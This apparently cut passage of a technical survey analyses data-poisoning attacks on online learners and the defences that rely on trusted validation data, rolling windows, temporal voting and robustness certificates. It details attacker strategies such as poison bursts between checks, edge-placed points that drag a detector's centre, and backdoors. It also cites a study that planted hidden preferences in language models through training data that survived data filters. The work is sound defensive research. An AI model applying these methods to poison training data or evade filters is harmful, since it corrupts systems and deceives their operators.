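The attacker only needs to control a fraction a/(a + b) of the window, the threshold at which the damaged learner starts to look better. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 20%, the attacker's 2,000 samples could mislead the operator for about a tenth of the stream. In the spam example, where it was 2.9%, the same number of samples would be enough for about 69,000 messages, more than two thirds of the stream.

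A rolling window is much safer when poison arrives at random. If each sample independently has a 2% chance of being poison, a window of 1,000 will contain 20 poisoned samples on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the number will seldom exceed 35. In the experiments by Collinge and colleagues, poisoned images similarly arrived at random among the genuine ones while the attack lasted. Repeating their test with a rolling window would test the window against a steady 17% of poison, but not against a burst.

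Wang and Chaudhuri tested bursts with their Interval Attack, which searches for the best run of K consecutive examples to alter. The streams had 400 examples. In the experiments where they recorded which positions the attack chose, K was 40 (10% of the stream) for handwritten digits and 80 (20%) for a spam dataset. At the end of such a run, a rolling window of 100 examples would have been 40% poison for the digits and 80% for the spam.

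A short burst of poisoned samples can't change the examples in a clean set, but it can fall between two checks. If the operator scores the model on the clean set once every 10,000 samples, an attack lasting 2,000 samples may end early enough for a fast learner to recover before the next check. That check would show no damage, although users had received bad predictions before the model recovered.

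### Limiting the attacker by time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned samples can be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Someone who can post one sample online can often post thousands, while existing defences may tolerate poison only up to about 0.1% of the dataset. They propose limits on time instead. Earliness measures how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration measures how long it lasted:

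earliness = t(end) − t(first) + 1

duration = t(last) − t(first) + 1

t(first) and t(last) are the dates of the earliest and latest poisoned samples, and t(end) is the date when collection ends. If an operator collects data through December and the poisoned samples date from March through May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months.

The attacker can insert or remove any number of samples during the attack but can't forge their dates. This assumption is reasonable when the operator's own system records when each sample arrives. The attacker still has some control over dates, because they could block an honest upload and resubmit it later, which would give it a new date.

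Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods. The latest k models then vote on each prediction. With monthly periods and n = 1, an attack that began in the last 11 months can affect at most 11 models. If k is 24 and all the models would otherwise agree, those 11 can't change the result. A larger n weakens the protection, because each month's data then trains several models. An attack that lasts m months can affect up to m + n − 1 models, so with n = 3 a ten-month attack can affect 12 of the 24 and could tie a vote that would otherwise be unanimous.

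The operator can do this calculation for any prediction by counting votes. If some of the data is already poisoned, the result is still valid and gives the minimum length of a past attack that could have changed the prediction. Temporal aggregation therefore assumes that the dates are reliable and that the attacker hasn't been active for too long, but it doesn't need a clean set or a mostly honest window.

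To test it, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines in 41 categories from the news site HuffPost, published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. Each month, the system predicted the categories of new headlines after training only on earlier months. They used the first 36 months only for training, which left 91,329 headlines for testing. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and the vote with n = 1 and k = 24 was only slightly less accurate. The vote was provably safe, for what Wang and Feizi call a sizable share of the headlines, from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

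A reliable limit on how early the attacker could have started poisoning the stream would also give the operator a clean validation set, because every sample from before then would be unpoisoned. However, those samples could be too old to be useful. When Wang and Feizi trained on headlines from the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, although accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. If older headlines reduce accuracy when used for training, they would probably also be poor data for testing a current model.

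### One poisoned task

Pawlak and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the data for only one task in a sequence, can't see the model, and knows nothing about the tasks before or after. The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network first learned 50 classes together, then ten more in each of five further tasks, without keeping any earlier images. The attacker poisoned the fourth task.

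In the BAIT attack, the attacker blurs every training image in five of the ten classes in one task. The network can then tell some classes apart by checking for blur instead of learning what the objects look like. The blurred images make up half of the poisoned task but only 5% of all the training data. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a training method that discourages changes to the network's earlier predictions, BAIT lowered final accuracy over all 100 classes from 48.8% to 39.9%. The BASE attack, which blurs all ten classes and so twice as many images, lowered accuracy to 39.1%.

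The damage came largely from concentrating the poison. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all 100 classes at once, the same BAIT images reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes but had almost no effect on the others. When the network learned the classes in sequence, its accuracy on the later, clean tasks also fell, from 69.7% to 62.3%. Blurring only 80% of the images in the five classes was much less effective. The result also depends on the training method. With a different method, elastic weight consolidation, BAIT reduced final accuracy only from 33.9% to 31.8%. When the network could keep 2,000 earlier images and train on them again, the damage to other tasks disappeared, but Pawlak and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that all the stored images are clean.

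The validation score didn't show the drop in accuracy on this task because the validation images were poisoned too. An older clean set couldn't have replaced them, because each task introduces classes the operator has never seen. The operator also doesn't know what accuracy to expect on a new task, so a mediocre score isn't evidence of an attack. Clean images from earlier tasks could show whether the model had forgotten more than usual, but this operator keeps none.

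Their rollback scheme therefore relies on the network's internal activations instead, and the operator skips any task that triggers a rollback. The detector compares the average activations on the task's images before and after training. The distance between the two averages grows as the calculation includes more layers, and it grows faster for a poisoned task. The detector expresses this growth as an angle. To set the threshold, the operator picks one early task that they assume is clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and takes the largest angle. The scheme still needs trusted data, but only for that one task.

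With this threshold, the detector's overall accuracy was 92.3% for BASE and 86.2% for BAIT. These figures are hard to interpret because Pawlak and colleagues describe the test tasks as 92% clean and 8% poisoned. A detector that labeled every task clean would be 92% accurate, about the same as theirs on BASE and better than theirs on BAIT.

However, their detailed results fit a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones rather than that mix, and always answering "clean" on such a test would score only 69%. The detector passed 44 of the 45 clean tasks and caught 16 of the 20 BASE attacks and 12 of the 20 BAIT attacks. If it performed equally well on 100 tasks with eight poisoned, it would catch about six BASE attacks or five BAIT attacks and wrongly reject two clean tasks. The detector is useful, but it would miss three of the eight BAIT attacks, and each false alarm would stop the model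 from learning ten legitimate classes.

### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of damage. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete method for standard training procedures, meaning that it certifies a model exactly when no permitted attack can succeed. Bose, Lessard and colleagues point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), the research behind ServiceNow's post, that earlier certificates cover only static attackers, who prepare all their poison before training begins. They count Wang and Feizi's attacker as static because, although it spreads poison over time, it doesn't react to the learner.

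Bose and colleagues allow the attacker to see every past state of the model and choose each poisoned sample in response. At each step the learner receives a poisoned sample with fixed probability ν and an honest sample otherwise. Each poisoned sample must come from a permitted set, for example inputs below a certain length. Their certificate bounds the attacker's average damage over the long run.

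The proof uses a function h(θ), which gives a number to every possible state of the model. Let M be the largest value of

A(θ) + E[h(θ′)] − h(θ)

over all states θ and all permitted poison, where θ′ is the next state and E denotes the average over its possible values. Adding up this expression over many steps cancels every h term except the first and last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, so the average damage can't exceed M. Any h gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for one that makes M small.

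For example, suppose a learner estimates an average with the update θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where z is the new sample and η = 0.01. Every honest sample is 0, poison can be anything from −10 to 10, and ν is 2%. If the damage is the squared error θ², an attacker who always sends 10 causes average damage of 0.050. Choosing h(θ) = 86θ² gives M = 0.058. No attacker can exceed this average in the long run, even by reacting to the learner, and always sending 10 comes close to it.

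Bose and colleagues tested their certificates on linear classifiers for pairs of classes from three image collections, with ν between 1% and 5%. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the certificates allowed. They also tested a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, and poor settings left it much more vulnerable. ServiceNow's post suggests uses such as fraud detection, but the guarantees have been worked out only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

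The certificate still depends on trusted data, because calculating it requires the distribution of honest samples, which an online operator seldom knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the learner's settings on related datasets. For instance, before training a classifier to separate the digits 1 and 7, they tuned it on pairs such as 4 and 9. If an attacker had poisoned those datasets, the calculation would start from the wrong distribution.

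The fixed probability ν also means the attacker can choose what to send but not when. In the example above, 2,000 poisoned samples would arrive at random points in a stream of 100,000. If the attacker could send them all in a row, the estimate would climb almost to 10, and the average squared error over the whole stream would be about 1.9, more than 30 times the certified limit.

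## How clean and how large must a trusted validation set be?

How clean and how large the set must be depends on how the operator uses it. If the operator only counts the model's mistakes on the set, a few poisoned samples are tolerable, but noticing moderate damage may take thousands of samples. Fitting a filter to the set may take only 100 samples, but a single poisoned one can make the filter useless.

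### Measuring the harm one message does

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact in 2008 for the SpamBayes filter. To test a message Q, the operator draws 20 messages at random for training and 50 for validation, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus Q, and compares their mistakes on the 50. After five such draws, the operator keeps Q out of training if adding it caused too many extra mistakes on average.

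The tiny training set magnifies the harm. Q is almost 5% of the 21 messages, but it would be 0.01% of a training set of 10,000, where its effect would usually be too small to measure.

The method caught every message in seven versions of the dictionary attack, which fills spam with ordinary words. Training on any one attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between those numbers separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues call it preliminary.

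The method failed against the targeted attack on a competitor's bid. The attacker's spam causes harm when the bid arrives, and the 50 validation messages contained nothing like the bid. Drawing 5,000 messages instead of 50 would help only if some of them resembled the bid.

Nelson and colleagues drew both sets from the mail that the filter was about to train on, so their method needs a mostly clean pool, but not a separate clean set. If 1% of the pool were dictionary attacks, 18% of the 20-message training sets would contain at least one. Adding another attack message to one of those sets would probably do less harm, so it might go undetected.

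Another defence had a similar problem. It trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose the scores at which the filter called a message spam or legitimate. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

### Filters fitted on clean data

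Reject On Negative Impact has to train several small filters for every message. A cheaper gate learns once what normal examples look like and checks each new example against that. Wang and colleagues analyse two gates of this kind for classifiers with labels +1 and −1. In both, the operator first averages the inputs of each class in a clean set, which gives two centres, μ₊ and μ₋. The centroid defence accepts an example (x, y) if x is within a distance τ of the centre for its label. The Slab defence accepts it if

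|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

The vector μ₊ − μ₋ points from one class centre to the other. Slab measures how far the example lies from its own class's centre along that direction only.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the centres are (2, 0) for the label +1 and (−2, 0) for −1. Their difference is (4, 0), so the score of an example labelled +1 is four times the gap between its first number and 2. An input of (−2, 0) with the false label +1 scores 16, so a filter with τ = 6 rejects it. The filter accepts +1 examples only if their first number is between 0.5 and 3.5. For −1 examples, the range is −3.5 to −0.5.

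In logistic regression, every accepted example then raises the model's first weight, so no amount of poison can reverse the classifier. The same is true when an honest annotator supplies the labels. But if τ is above 8, the filter accepts some +1 examples whose first number is negative, and the attacker can use these to lower the weight.

This protection depends on computing the centres from the clean data and then keeping them fixed. The attacker may know the filter exactly, but can't change it by sending samples to the stream. If the operator recalculated the centres from accepted samples, the attacker could shift the permitted range by sending samples near its edge.

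Wang and colleagues tested both filters, and a limit on input length, on streams that were 10% poison. The tasks were to classify breast tumours from nine measurements, film reviews as positive or negative, handwritten digits as 1 or 7, and small pictures as bags or sandals. Slab was the most effective defence on all four tasks. The length limit was the least effective overall, and the centroid defence beat it on every task except film reviews. Slab also kept errors low in a second test with 20% poison.

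The error rate was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of clean examples, so the protection requires discarding 30% or 10% of them. Stricter filters removed too much of what the model needed to learn.

The clean sets in these experiments were large compared with the streams. The tumour classifier had 100 clean examples for a stream of 400, and the review classifier had 5,000 for a stream of 1,000. An operator with 5,000 trusted reviews could have trained on them and ignored the stream, at least until the reviews went out of date.

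Wang and colleagues also designed attacks on the clean set. In the example above, suppose the operator calculated each centre from 100 clean examples, and inputs can be up to 10 units long. If an attacker adds five copies of (−10, 0) labelled +1, the positive centre moves from (2, 0) to (1.43, 0). With τ still at 6, the filter accepts +1 examples whose first number is as low as −0.32, so the guarantee no longer holds. The five copies make up 2.4% of the clean set. In experiments, these attacks were highly effective against the centroid defence and worked moderately to very well against Slab on some datasets.

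### What a few poisoned samples do

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured this sensitivity for five defences that need clean data. The Frequency Detector looks for fine patterns that indicate an image is poisoned. MNTD judges whether a trained network contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove a backdoor from a network, and MW-Net uses clean samples to decide how to weight each training sample.

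| Defence | Poison in the clean set | Measure | With a pure set | With the poison | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (AUC) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% (guessing) |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor success after removal | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor success after removal | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
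| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poison. That is true of I-BAU and nearly true of the Frequency Detector, but Neural Cleanse's set contained 3% poison, and MW-Net still did much better than no defence when a fifth of its set was mislabelled.

An error rate is far less sensitive. If a share q of the clean set is poison, and the model's error rate is e on the honest samples and e′ on the poisoned ones, the operator measures

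(1 − q)e + qe′

The measured error rate differs from e by at most q. One poisoned image in 100 can change it by one percentage point, and eight in 1,000 can change it by 0.8 of a point. In the earlier spam example, where the damaged filter's error rate was three points higher on honest mail, 1% poison would shrink the measured gap to about two points, so the operator would still choose the right filter. A single sample can change average log loss by any amount, so an operator who uses it should cap each sample's loss.

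A fitted defence can fail sharply because one sample may be the only evidence about a particular feature. Suppose an operator trains a logistic regression detector on examples marked clean or poisoned, and one image marked clean contains the attacker's trigger. Each example changes only the weights of the features it contains. If no other training image contains the trigger, that image alone determines the trigger's weight, however many other images there are, and training will adjust the weight until the detector treats the trigger as a sign of a clean image.

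Zeng and colleagues explain I-BAU's failure in a similar way. The method adds an approximate trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them, so that the network stops associating the trigger with the attacker's label. Poisoned images in the validation set reinforce that association. Neural Cleanse adds the trigger to more of its images, which probably explains why it tolerated more poison.

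### Finding clean samples in a poisoned dataset

An operator who can't collect data by a separate, trusted route has to select clean samples from the contaminated data. To test whether people can do this, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and had three people inspect each set.

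The inspectors were fairly good at spotting wrong labels, missing 8% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the label and 11% when the attacker had changed both the label and the image. But when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the correct label, they missed more than 86%, compared with the 90% or so they would have missed by marking images at random. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

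At these rates, an inspector who starts with 900 clean and 100 poisoned images keeps about 818 of the clean ones. If the attacker changed labels as well as images, about 11 poisoned images remain, or 1.3% of the set, which is more than the 0.8% that made I-BAU fail. If the attacker changed only the images, 86 remain, and inspection has lowered the poisoned share only from 10% to 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with larger pictures or with email, neither of which the study tested.

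Zeng and colleagues also tried five automated methods that rank samples by how unusual they look. Several did worse than random selection in some tests. One method selected images close to a reconstruction of a typical member of each class. Against a backdoor attack called Narcissus, all 100 images it selected from the attacked class were poisoned. The Narcissus trigger is a pattern that a classifier strongly associates with the target class, so the poisoned images probably looked more typical than the clean ones.

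Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poison. It looks for a subset B of the data that solves

maximise Σ ℓ(θ(B), x, y), summed over the samples outside B

where θ(B) is the model trained on B. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1. A small network calculates the weight from the sample's loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, the method makes a second pass in which it alternately trains the classifier on the weighted samples and adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the samples it is leaving out. It repeats the process with different random seeds, tests altered copies of each image, and keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

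In tests with 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected included no poison. Two attacks designed to get past it also failed. On a dataset of road signs, I-BAU reduced a backdoor's success rate to 10.65% with Meta-Sift's selection, but only to 96.55% with a random selection from the contaminated data.

The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in every class, so it could fail on recent stream data that an attacker had filled with a burst of poison. It can also reliably select only a small part of the data. On the road-sign dataset, precision remained high for about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, in the hardest case.

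Meta-Sift is probably better for removing backdoors than for measuring accuracy. It favours samples that a model fits consistently, so an error rate measured on them would tend to be too low. It would also tend to leave out the first clean examples of something new, such as a phishing campaign, because a model trained on older messages has a high loss on them. Filtering can also fail completely. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden preferences in language models through training data, and the attack still worked after each of 11 data-level defences.

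### Using verified poison as well

When careful inspection confirms that a sample is poisoned, most defences discard it, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as evidence. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments, the defender had only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE trains nothing on them. It uses a network trained on a different image collection to turn each image into a list of features, and then scores every unverified image x by

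g(x) = Σ g(j) exp(κ s(x, j)) / Σ exp(κ s(x, j)), with both sums over the verified images j

Here g(j) is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, s(x, j) is the similarity between the features of images x and j, and κ sets how much the most similar images count. The score is a weighted average of the g(j) values, and SAGE removes image x if its score is at least 0.5. If x is equally similar to all 22 images, 2 of which are poisoned, its score is 2/22, or about 0.09. With κ = 13, the score reaches 0.5 if x is about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

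Han and colleagues tested three attacks that each aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the training data, and between a third and a half of those were clean. Meta-Sift's ranking was much less useful, because discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest removed at most 105 of the poisoned ones on average.

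SAGE did less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but that of another attack only from 94% to 46%. SAGE also did worse when Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class. It then needed about five verified poisoned images to find most of the poison, and it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

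Han and colleagues did not test what happens if some of the images verified as clean are really poisoned, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose κ = 13 and a poisoned image is 0.4 more similar to other poisoned images than to clean ones. The image scores 95% if the verified set is correct, 64% if one of the 20 verified images is poisoned, and 49% if two are, in which case SAGE keeps it.

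Finding the two verified poisoned images may be the hardest part. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector must check about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of the poison, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues, would need to check about 1,400 and would wrongly flag about 130 clean images. SAGE therefore suits an operator who has already investigated an attack and wants to find the rest of its poison, but it offers little help with a new attack whose poison looks different.

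### How many samples an accuracy check needs

A perfectly clean set can still be too small. If a model's true error rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n random samples is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 10% and n = 200, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The measured rate will therefore fall between about 6% and 14% in 95% of such samples, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

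Suppose the operator knows that the normal error rate is p₀ and wants to detect a rise to p₁. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects the rise 80% of the time needs about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table applies this formula to a normal error rate of 10%.

| Error rate after the attack | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 |
| 12% | 1,850 |
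| 15% | 316 |
| 20% | 86 |

Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the rise, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many samples. With 200 samples, the operator would detect a rise to 12% only about 18% of the time. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 16%.

These figures assume that the operator already knows the normal rate. If they have to estimate it from a separate sample, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,840 samples before the attack and another 3,840 after it.

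Testing both versions of the model on the same samples is much more efficient. Samples that both versions get right, or both get wrong, tell the operator nothing about which is better. Let u be the share that only the new version gets wrong and v the share that only the old version gets wrong. The difference in error rate is u − v, and its standard error is

√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n)

If u is 3% and v is 1%, the new version's error rate is two points higher. On 200 shared samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 points if each version had its own 200 samples. Detecting the rise with the same reliability as before takes about 780 shared samples instead of two sets of 3,840. Reject On Negative Impact likewise tests the filters with and without Q on the same 50 messages. This comparison requires an earlier version of the model, which a rollback system already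 keeps.

A validation set large enough to measure average accuracy can still contain too few examples of a rare class. If phishing makes up 2% of mail, a random set of 200 messages contains about four phishing messages. An attack that raised the filter's miss rate on phishing from 25% to 50% would add only about one mistake. The operator can instead collect a fixed number of messages from each class and weight each class by its share of mail when calculating the overall average.

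That works only for kinds of error the operator thinks to measure. Detecting a rise in error from 12% to 25%, as in the attack that made a classifier confuse 6 and 9, takes about 60 images of those two digits, or 300 images in a set with equal numbers of all ten digits. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so an operator who monitors every pair needs a stricter test for each to avoid constant false alarms, which increases the set to about 600 images.

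Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate 100 times, each time on new samples, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.05% per check reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% then takes about 4,340 samples per check.

A gate that keeps accepting whichever model does best on the same 200 samples will tend to choose models that happen to suit those samples. If 20 models all had a true error rate of 10% and made unrelated mistakes, the best would show an error rate of about 6% on those samples. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. An operator can check for it by occasionally scoring the accepted model on clean samples that the gate never uses.

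### Why a larger set doesn't reveal a backdoor

Collecting more validation samples doesn't help detect a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a road-sign classifier trained on clean data was right on 97.55% of clean test images. After the Narcissus attack, it was right on 97.83%, and the trigger worked every time. An operator comparing the two versions by their accuracy on clean images would have preferred the poisoned one, even with a million images.

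It is impractical to wait for the trigger to appear by chance in ordinary messages or images. If one clean sample in 100,000 contains it, the operator needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the model then misclassified that sample, a single mistake would not look suspicious.

Clean samples can still help if the operator uses them to search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the model assign them to one class. It then trains the model to ignore that pattern. With 1,000 clean images, this reduced a backdoor's success rate from 97% to 19%. But Neural Cleanse is one of the defences that lost most of their effect when a few poisoned images got into the clean set. Methods that can remove a backdoor need much purer data than an accuracy check, which tolerates slight contamination but can't detect a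 backdoor.

### When most of the data is bad

A small trusted set is most valuable when honest samples are in the minority. If only a quarter of the data is honest, an attacker can add three false datasets that are each as large and consistent as the real one, and no algorithm can tell from the data alone which of the four is genuine. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) prove in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that if the honest data isn't too widely spread, an algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to correct. The length of the list depends on the honest share of the data. With a small verified sample, the algorithm can then choose a candidate from the list, a setting they call semi-verified learning.

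Choosing from a list takes far fewer verified samples than training a model would. To estimate the error rates of k candidates to within ten percentage points, with a 95% chance that all the estimates are that accurate, the operator needs at most

n = ln(40k) / 0.02

verified samples. This is 254 samples for four candidates and 415 for 100, so 25 times as many candidates require only about 60% more samples. For two candidates it is 219, close to the 200 clean samples that Collinge and colleagues used to choose between a fast and a slow learner. The formula holds however many parameters the models have, provided that the operator didn't use the verified samples to train them.

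Good candidates are harder to obtain than a good validation set. In the mixture of two learners, a long attack can damage both candidates, and even a perfect validation set would only identify the less damaged one. The algorithms of Charikar and colleagues avoid this problem by building a list of candidates that includes a good one, but they work on a complete dataset, not a stream.

In *HINT*, Van, Carey and Wu (2023) used a small trusted set of 1,000 validation images to help train a network on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their method estimates how a small change to each pixel of a training image would affect the average loss on the validation images. It then slightly changes the pixels of the most influential training images in the direction that should lower that loss.

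With no poison, HINT reached 93.64% accuracy, almost the same as the 93.86% from ordinary training. When every training image was poisoned, ordinary training reached 48.62% and HINT reached 90.79%. The 1,000 validation images alone could not have produced a model this accurate, so the network must have learned a great deal from the poisoned images.

That was possible because the attacks had changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, leaving the original photographs mostly intact. False spam reports or invented examples may contain nothing useful to recover. HINT also uses the validation images to alter the training data, which is closer to fitting a filter than to counting mistakes. Van and colleagues assumed that all 1,000 validation images were clean and did not test the effect of a few poisoned ones.

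## How long should a rolling window be, and can slow poisoning move it?

An attacker can gradually shift a rolling window with samples that each differ only slightly from earlier ones, because the window includes some of the poisoned samples it is meant to help detect. A longer window slows this shift because each sample has less effect on the average, but it also slows the window's response to legitimate drift.

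Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can move such a window. They studied a detector that learns what normal web traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. The detector uses a single window both to train its model and to filter new training points. Rolling-window validation instead uses the window to score a separate model, so the results apply only by analogy. But in both cases, the samples an attacker gets into the window become part of the standard for judging later ones.

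### A detector that follows the average

The detector represents each request to a web server as a point x and keeps the average c of the n points in its window. It accepts a new point if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

which means that x lies within a distance r, the radius, of the centre c. The detector adds accepted points to the window and recalculates c. It raises an alarm at all other points and doesn't train on them.

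The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit, a request that makes the server run harmful code. The exploit lies at a point A outside the radius. Poison outside the radius has no effect, so the attacker does best to place each poisoned point on the edge of the accepted region, directly towards A. Each accepted point moves the centre a little towards A, so the next can lie a little farther out. The attack succeeds when the centre is close enough for the detector to accept A itself. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress D as the distance the centre has moved towards A, divided by r.

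Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the centre and the radius but can only add points. They also assume that the window starts with innocent points and that an operator sets the radius by hand. They note that an attacker could also poison the radius if it adjusted itself to the data.

### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

Suppose first that the attacker sends every new point. If the detector keeps all the points it has ever accepted, the k-th poisoned point moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius, where n is the number of innocent points at the start. Adding up these steps gives a limit on progress after i poisoned points:

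D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance D. But a detector that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly, which defeats the purpose of learning online.

With a fixed window, every new point replaces something. The simplest version to analyse removes a copy of the current average each time, so a poisoned point one radius from the centre always moves it by 1/n of a radius. Progress is then

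D = i/n

For n = 1,000 and D = 5, the attacker needs 5,000 points, compared with about 147,400 if the detector has unlimited memory.

An ordinary rolling window removes its oldest point instead. Kloft and Laskov treat this case as similar, but it is somewhat worse for the defender. Once poison fills the window, the centre lies about halfway between the oldest and newest points. The newest point is one radius ahead of the centre, so the window spans about two radii and moves about that far for every n points. The table compares the three rules for n = 1,000. The last column assumes that the original innocent points leave the window in no particular order.

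| Distance moved, in radii | Unlimited memory | Fixed window, average removed | Fixed window, oldest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

The length of memory matters most when the attacker's target is far from normal data, because the rules differ greatly at that distance but hardly at all when the target is close.

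Kloft and Laskov also tried removing whichever old point was most similar to the new one, which might keep the window varied. In simulations with 100 points, the attacker still progressed linearly. Progress was about as slow as with unlimited memory when the data had few dimensions, but faster than D = i/n when the data had many.

### The ceiling on a steady attacker

Most streams also contain honest data, which pulls the centre back. Suppose each new point is poison with probability ν, and honest points are on average where the centre started. A poisoned point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, and an honest point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change at each step is

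[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The two forces balance when this equals zero, at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

Expected progress never exceeds this ceiling, however long the attack lasts. The window length n divides the whole expression, so it changes how fast the centre approaches the ceiling but not where the ceiling is. Kloft and Laskov give the expected progress after i points as

D = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] ν/(1 − ν)

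The table shows how many points, honest and poisoned together, it takes to get 90% of the way to the ceiling.

| Attacker's share | Ceiling, in radii | Points needed with n = 1,000 | Points needed with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 2,420 | 24,200 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 2,560 | 25,600 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 2,880 | 28,800 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 4,600 | 46,000 |

A window ten times as long makes the attack take ten times as long, but the centre ends up in the same place on average. The upper limit on how far the attack can move the centre is also the same if the window removes its oldest point.

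A longer window does make that average more dependable. The centre moves randomly as points enter and leave the window, and in a short window these movements can carry it past the ceiling. With a 10% share, the ceiling is 0.11 radii, and Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most 0.079 radii for a window of 100 points, but only 0.008 for 10,000. An exploit that requires the centre to move 0.18 radii could therefore occasionally succeed against the shorter window.

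The ceiling applies only when poison arrives at random among honest points. In the earlier example of a stream with 2% poison, the attacker could send all 2,000 poisoned samples in a row. By the formula D = i/n, this would move the centre of a 1,000-point window by two radii, about 100 times the ceiling for a 2% share, but the centre of a 10,000-point window by only 0.2 radii. A longer window therefore limits the damage from a burst but only delays the damage from a steady attack.

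An attacker may not need to send poison faster to make up a larger share of the traffic, because Kloft and Laskov point out that network traffic depends strongly on the time of day. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests an hour to a site that receives 19,000 honest requests an hour by day and 2,000 at night. The attacker's share rises from 5% by day to 33% at night, which raises the ceiling from 0.05 radii to 0.5.

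### Tests on real web traffic

To see how much traffic a real attacker would need, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, over ten days and used a random sample of 2,950. They generated 69 malicious requests from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

They first gave the attacker full control of a window of 250 requests, under the rule that removes the most similar old point. The attacker succeeded after sending roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the window's size.

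For an attacker with a limited share, they trained the detector on 1,000 innocent requests and set the radius so that it rejected only 0.1% of innocent traffic. The exploits lay just outside the accepted region, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from its edge. Setting the ceiling equal to that distance gives the smallest share with which an attack could succeed:

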